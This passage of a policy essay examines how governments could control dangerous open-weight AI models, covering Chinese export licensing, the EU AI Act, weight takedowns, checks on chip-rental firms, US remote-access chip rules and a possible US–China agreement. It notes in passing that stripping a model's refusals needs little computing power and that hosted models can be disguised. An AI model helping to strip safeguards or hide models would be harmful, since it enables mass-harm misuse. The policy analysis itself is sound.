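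Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* argues that Beijing isn't stopping open models now but is making clear that it can. That seems right, and this power may be the most useful feature of the system. Officials would learn about a release before it happened, and could stop granting licences automatically if a model looked dangerous enough. The controls still wouldn't cover developers in other countries or, because they apply only to exports, people inside China. Separate domestic rules may fill some of that gap. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that China's economic planning agency said in November that it was speeding up safety standards for AI developers.

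### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Chinese and Californian figure. The European Commission can also apply this label to smaller models. Developers of open-weight models are normally exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not if the model carries systemic risk. They must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, as developers of closed models must. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

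The Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is. The largest Chinese models, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, are above the European threshold but below the Chinese one. The Act rightly requires developers to deal with the risks before release. But nobody has to approve the release, so the rule depends on an honest assessment and the threat of a fine, and a small group with no European business has little to lose from a fine.

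Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. If the weights are public, this would stop only the developer's own distribution. The Act mostly does not cover people who alter a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals of harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of that. Özcan and colleagues concluded in 2025 that current governance frameworks were not equipped for models that nobody can recall, and the Act has not solved this problem.

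### Taking the files down

If officials discovered a dangerous ability after a model's weights were released, they could order Hugging Face and similar sites to remove the files. Meta requested such removals in 2023, after someone leaked the weights of its first LLaMA model, which it had offered only to approved researchers. Some copies were removed, but people went on sharing the files directly with each other. If there were 100,000 copies and the authorities deleted 99.9 per cent of them, 100 would remain, and anyone who had one could make more.

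Taking down copies of a model hinders people more when the model is large. At 100 megabits a second, K3's 1,561 GB take about 35 hours to download, while the 17 GB of Gemma 4 31B take 23 minutes. Few volunteers would want to store and share the larger files. Taking down copies with the safeguards removed might achieve more than taking down the original, because people who can't remove the safeguards themselves would have to look harder for such a copy. Neither kind of takedown would hinder a patient person who already has a private copy.

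### Checking who rents the machines

Once a very large model has been released, duties on companies that rent out chips are the measure most likely to reduce A, because most people who could afford to rent a server for K3 could not afford to buy one. A law could make these companies identify their customers, keep records and refuse service to anyone who runs a prohibited model. It could also require companies that offer shared copies to keep filters and monitoring switched on.

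If such checks worked everywhere and turned away 99 per cent of 300 million potential customers, A would fall to 3 million, plus those who own suitable hardware. But if one in ten rental companies ignored the rules, all 300 million could still rent from them, though not all at once, and they might have to pay more. The checks would not cover people who buy second-hand servers or use a small model at home.

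Identity checks reduce privacy, but banks and phone companies already carry out similar ones in many countries. Checking what customers do with the machines would be far more intrusive. A rental company normally can't see which model is running on a private server. To find out, it would have to inspect files that may include medical records or trade secrets, and an attacker could still disguise the model. Identity checks alone would probably catch few people before they misuse a model, but they would discourage anyone afraid of arrest and help the police find the others afterwards.

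### Controlling chips

The United States took a step in this direction on 16 November 2026, but for a different purpose. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips' worth of computing power to companies from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and certain other countries. Data centres and exporters must also investigate who owns or controls their customers. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too.

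The rule is aimed at training. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s, so a company could run about 23 copies without reaching the limit of about 750 H100s, and a lone attacker who needs one copy for an evening would be far below it. If each H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 750 of them would take about seven months to train a model like Kimi K2.5, and more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

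Chip controls can affect future models much more than those already released. Singh cites an estimate that remote access to chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. If Chinese developers lost much of that, their models might fall further behind the best closed ones, which would give defenders more time. The controls would also hinder anyone trying to train a model from a public recipe. But DeepSeek plans to train its next major model mainly on chips from China's Huawei, and a former OpenAI researcher claims that several Chinese companies have already used Nvidia chips they were not allowed to buy.

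Congress is also considering stricter laws. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and that one proposal in the Senate would have the Commerce Department track where chips go. Tracking could show that servers had moved to an unauthorised country, but not what someone asked a model to do.

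### Prosecuting users

Planning a massacre is already a crime almost everywhere. A new law could also punish people for possessing or sharing a dangerous model, which would let the police arrest someone before there was enough evidence of a plot.

The threat of prison does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack, as many of the people who would attempt mass murder do. It would work better against extortionists and thieves, who want to enjoy the money. The police would also have to find the offender, which would be hardest when the offender runs the model at home.

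A narrow offence seems more promising than a ban on downloading a popular model. In 2025 the British government proposed making it a crime to possess AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. A similar law could cover models altered to help with mass killing. It would barely affect honest companies, which have no use for such models, and it would give the people who make and distribute them a reason to stop. Those people are far fewer than the users, and many post their work under accounts that the police could trace. But one distributor in a country that doesn't cooperate could supply everyone else.

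### What an international agreement would have to cover

Every national control has the same gap: if even one country permits a model's release, people in all the others can get it. Just Security argues that if the United States shut down its own open-weight developers, the rest of the world would build on Chinese models. This is a good objection to one country acting alone, but it also supports making an international agreement.

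At first, the agreement would need only the United States and China as members, because nearly all the strongest models in 2026 came from those two countries. They could delay the release of a dangerous ability until developers elsewhere caught up. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> in five years, less than was used to train Kimi K2.5. By then, companies in dozens of countries could train such a model. A fixed threshold for computing power would also miss these later models, so the agreement would need to define dangerous models by what they can do in tests and use size only to decide which ones to test first.

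The agreement would have to restrict publication at home as well as exports. Both the letter to Anthropic and Announcement 48 treat the danger as foreigners getting the technology, but would-be mass murderers live in every country, and a file that millions of Chinese or Americans can download will soon spread worldwide. The agreement would also have to cover the training recipe, because publishing it would let developers outside the agreement train an equivalent model. Members would need to protect their weights from theft and adopt common rules for companies that rent out large numbers of chips.

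A violation would be easy to detect because nobody can publish weights in secret, whereas a government can hide a stockpile of weapons. But by the time the violation was visible, copies would already be out. Inspectors would therefore have to act before release, by tracking large training runs and testing models. That would mean letting foreigners, or at least an international body, look into some of the most valuable laboratories in each country.

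Countries without leading developers would also want something in return. They use open weights partly because they don't trust Washington or Beijing to keep a service running, as Macron's complaint illustrates. Some might agree if they were guaranteed access to closed models that no single government could cut off. Others could refuse and build their own, and members would then have to decide whether to deny them chips.

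In December 2026, China and the United States were not close to such an agreement, and neither had offered to stop its own developers from publishing a dangerous model if the other did the same. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said it wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control. But under the ministry's own draft rules, open releases would be approved almost automatically, and the newest US rules were meant to keep chips from Chinese companies.
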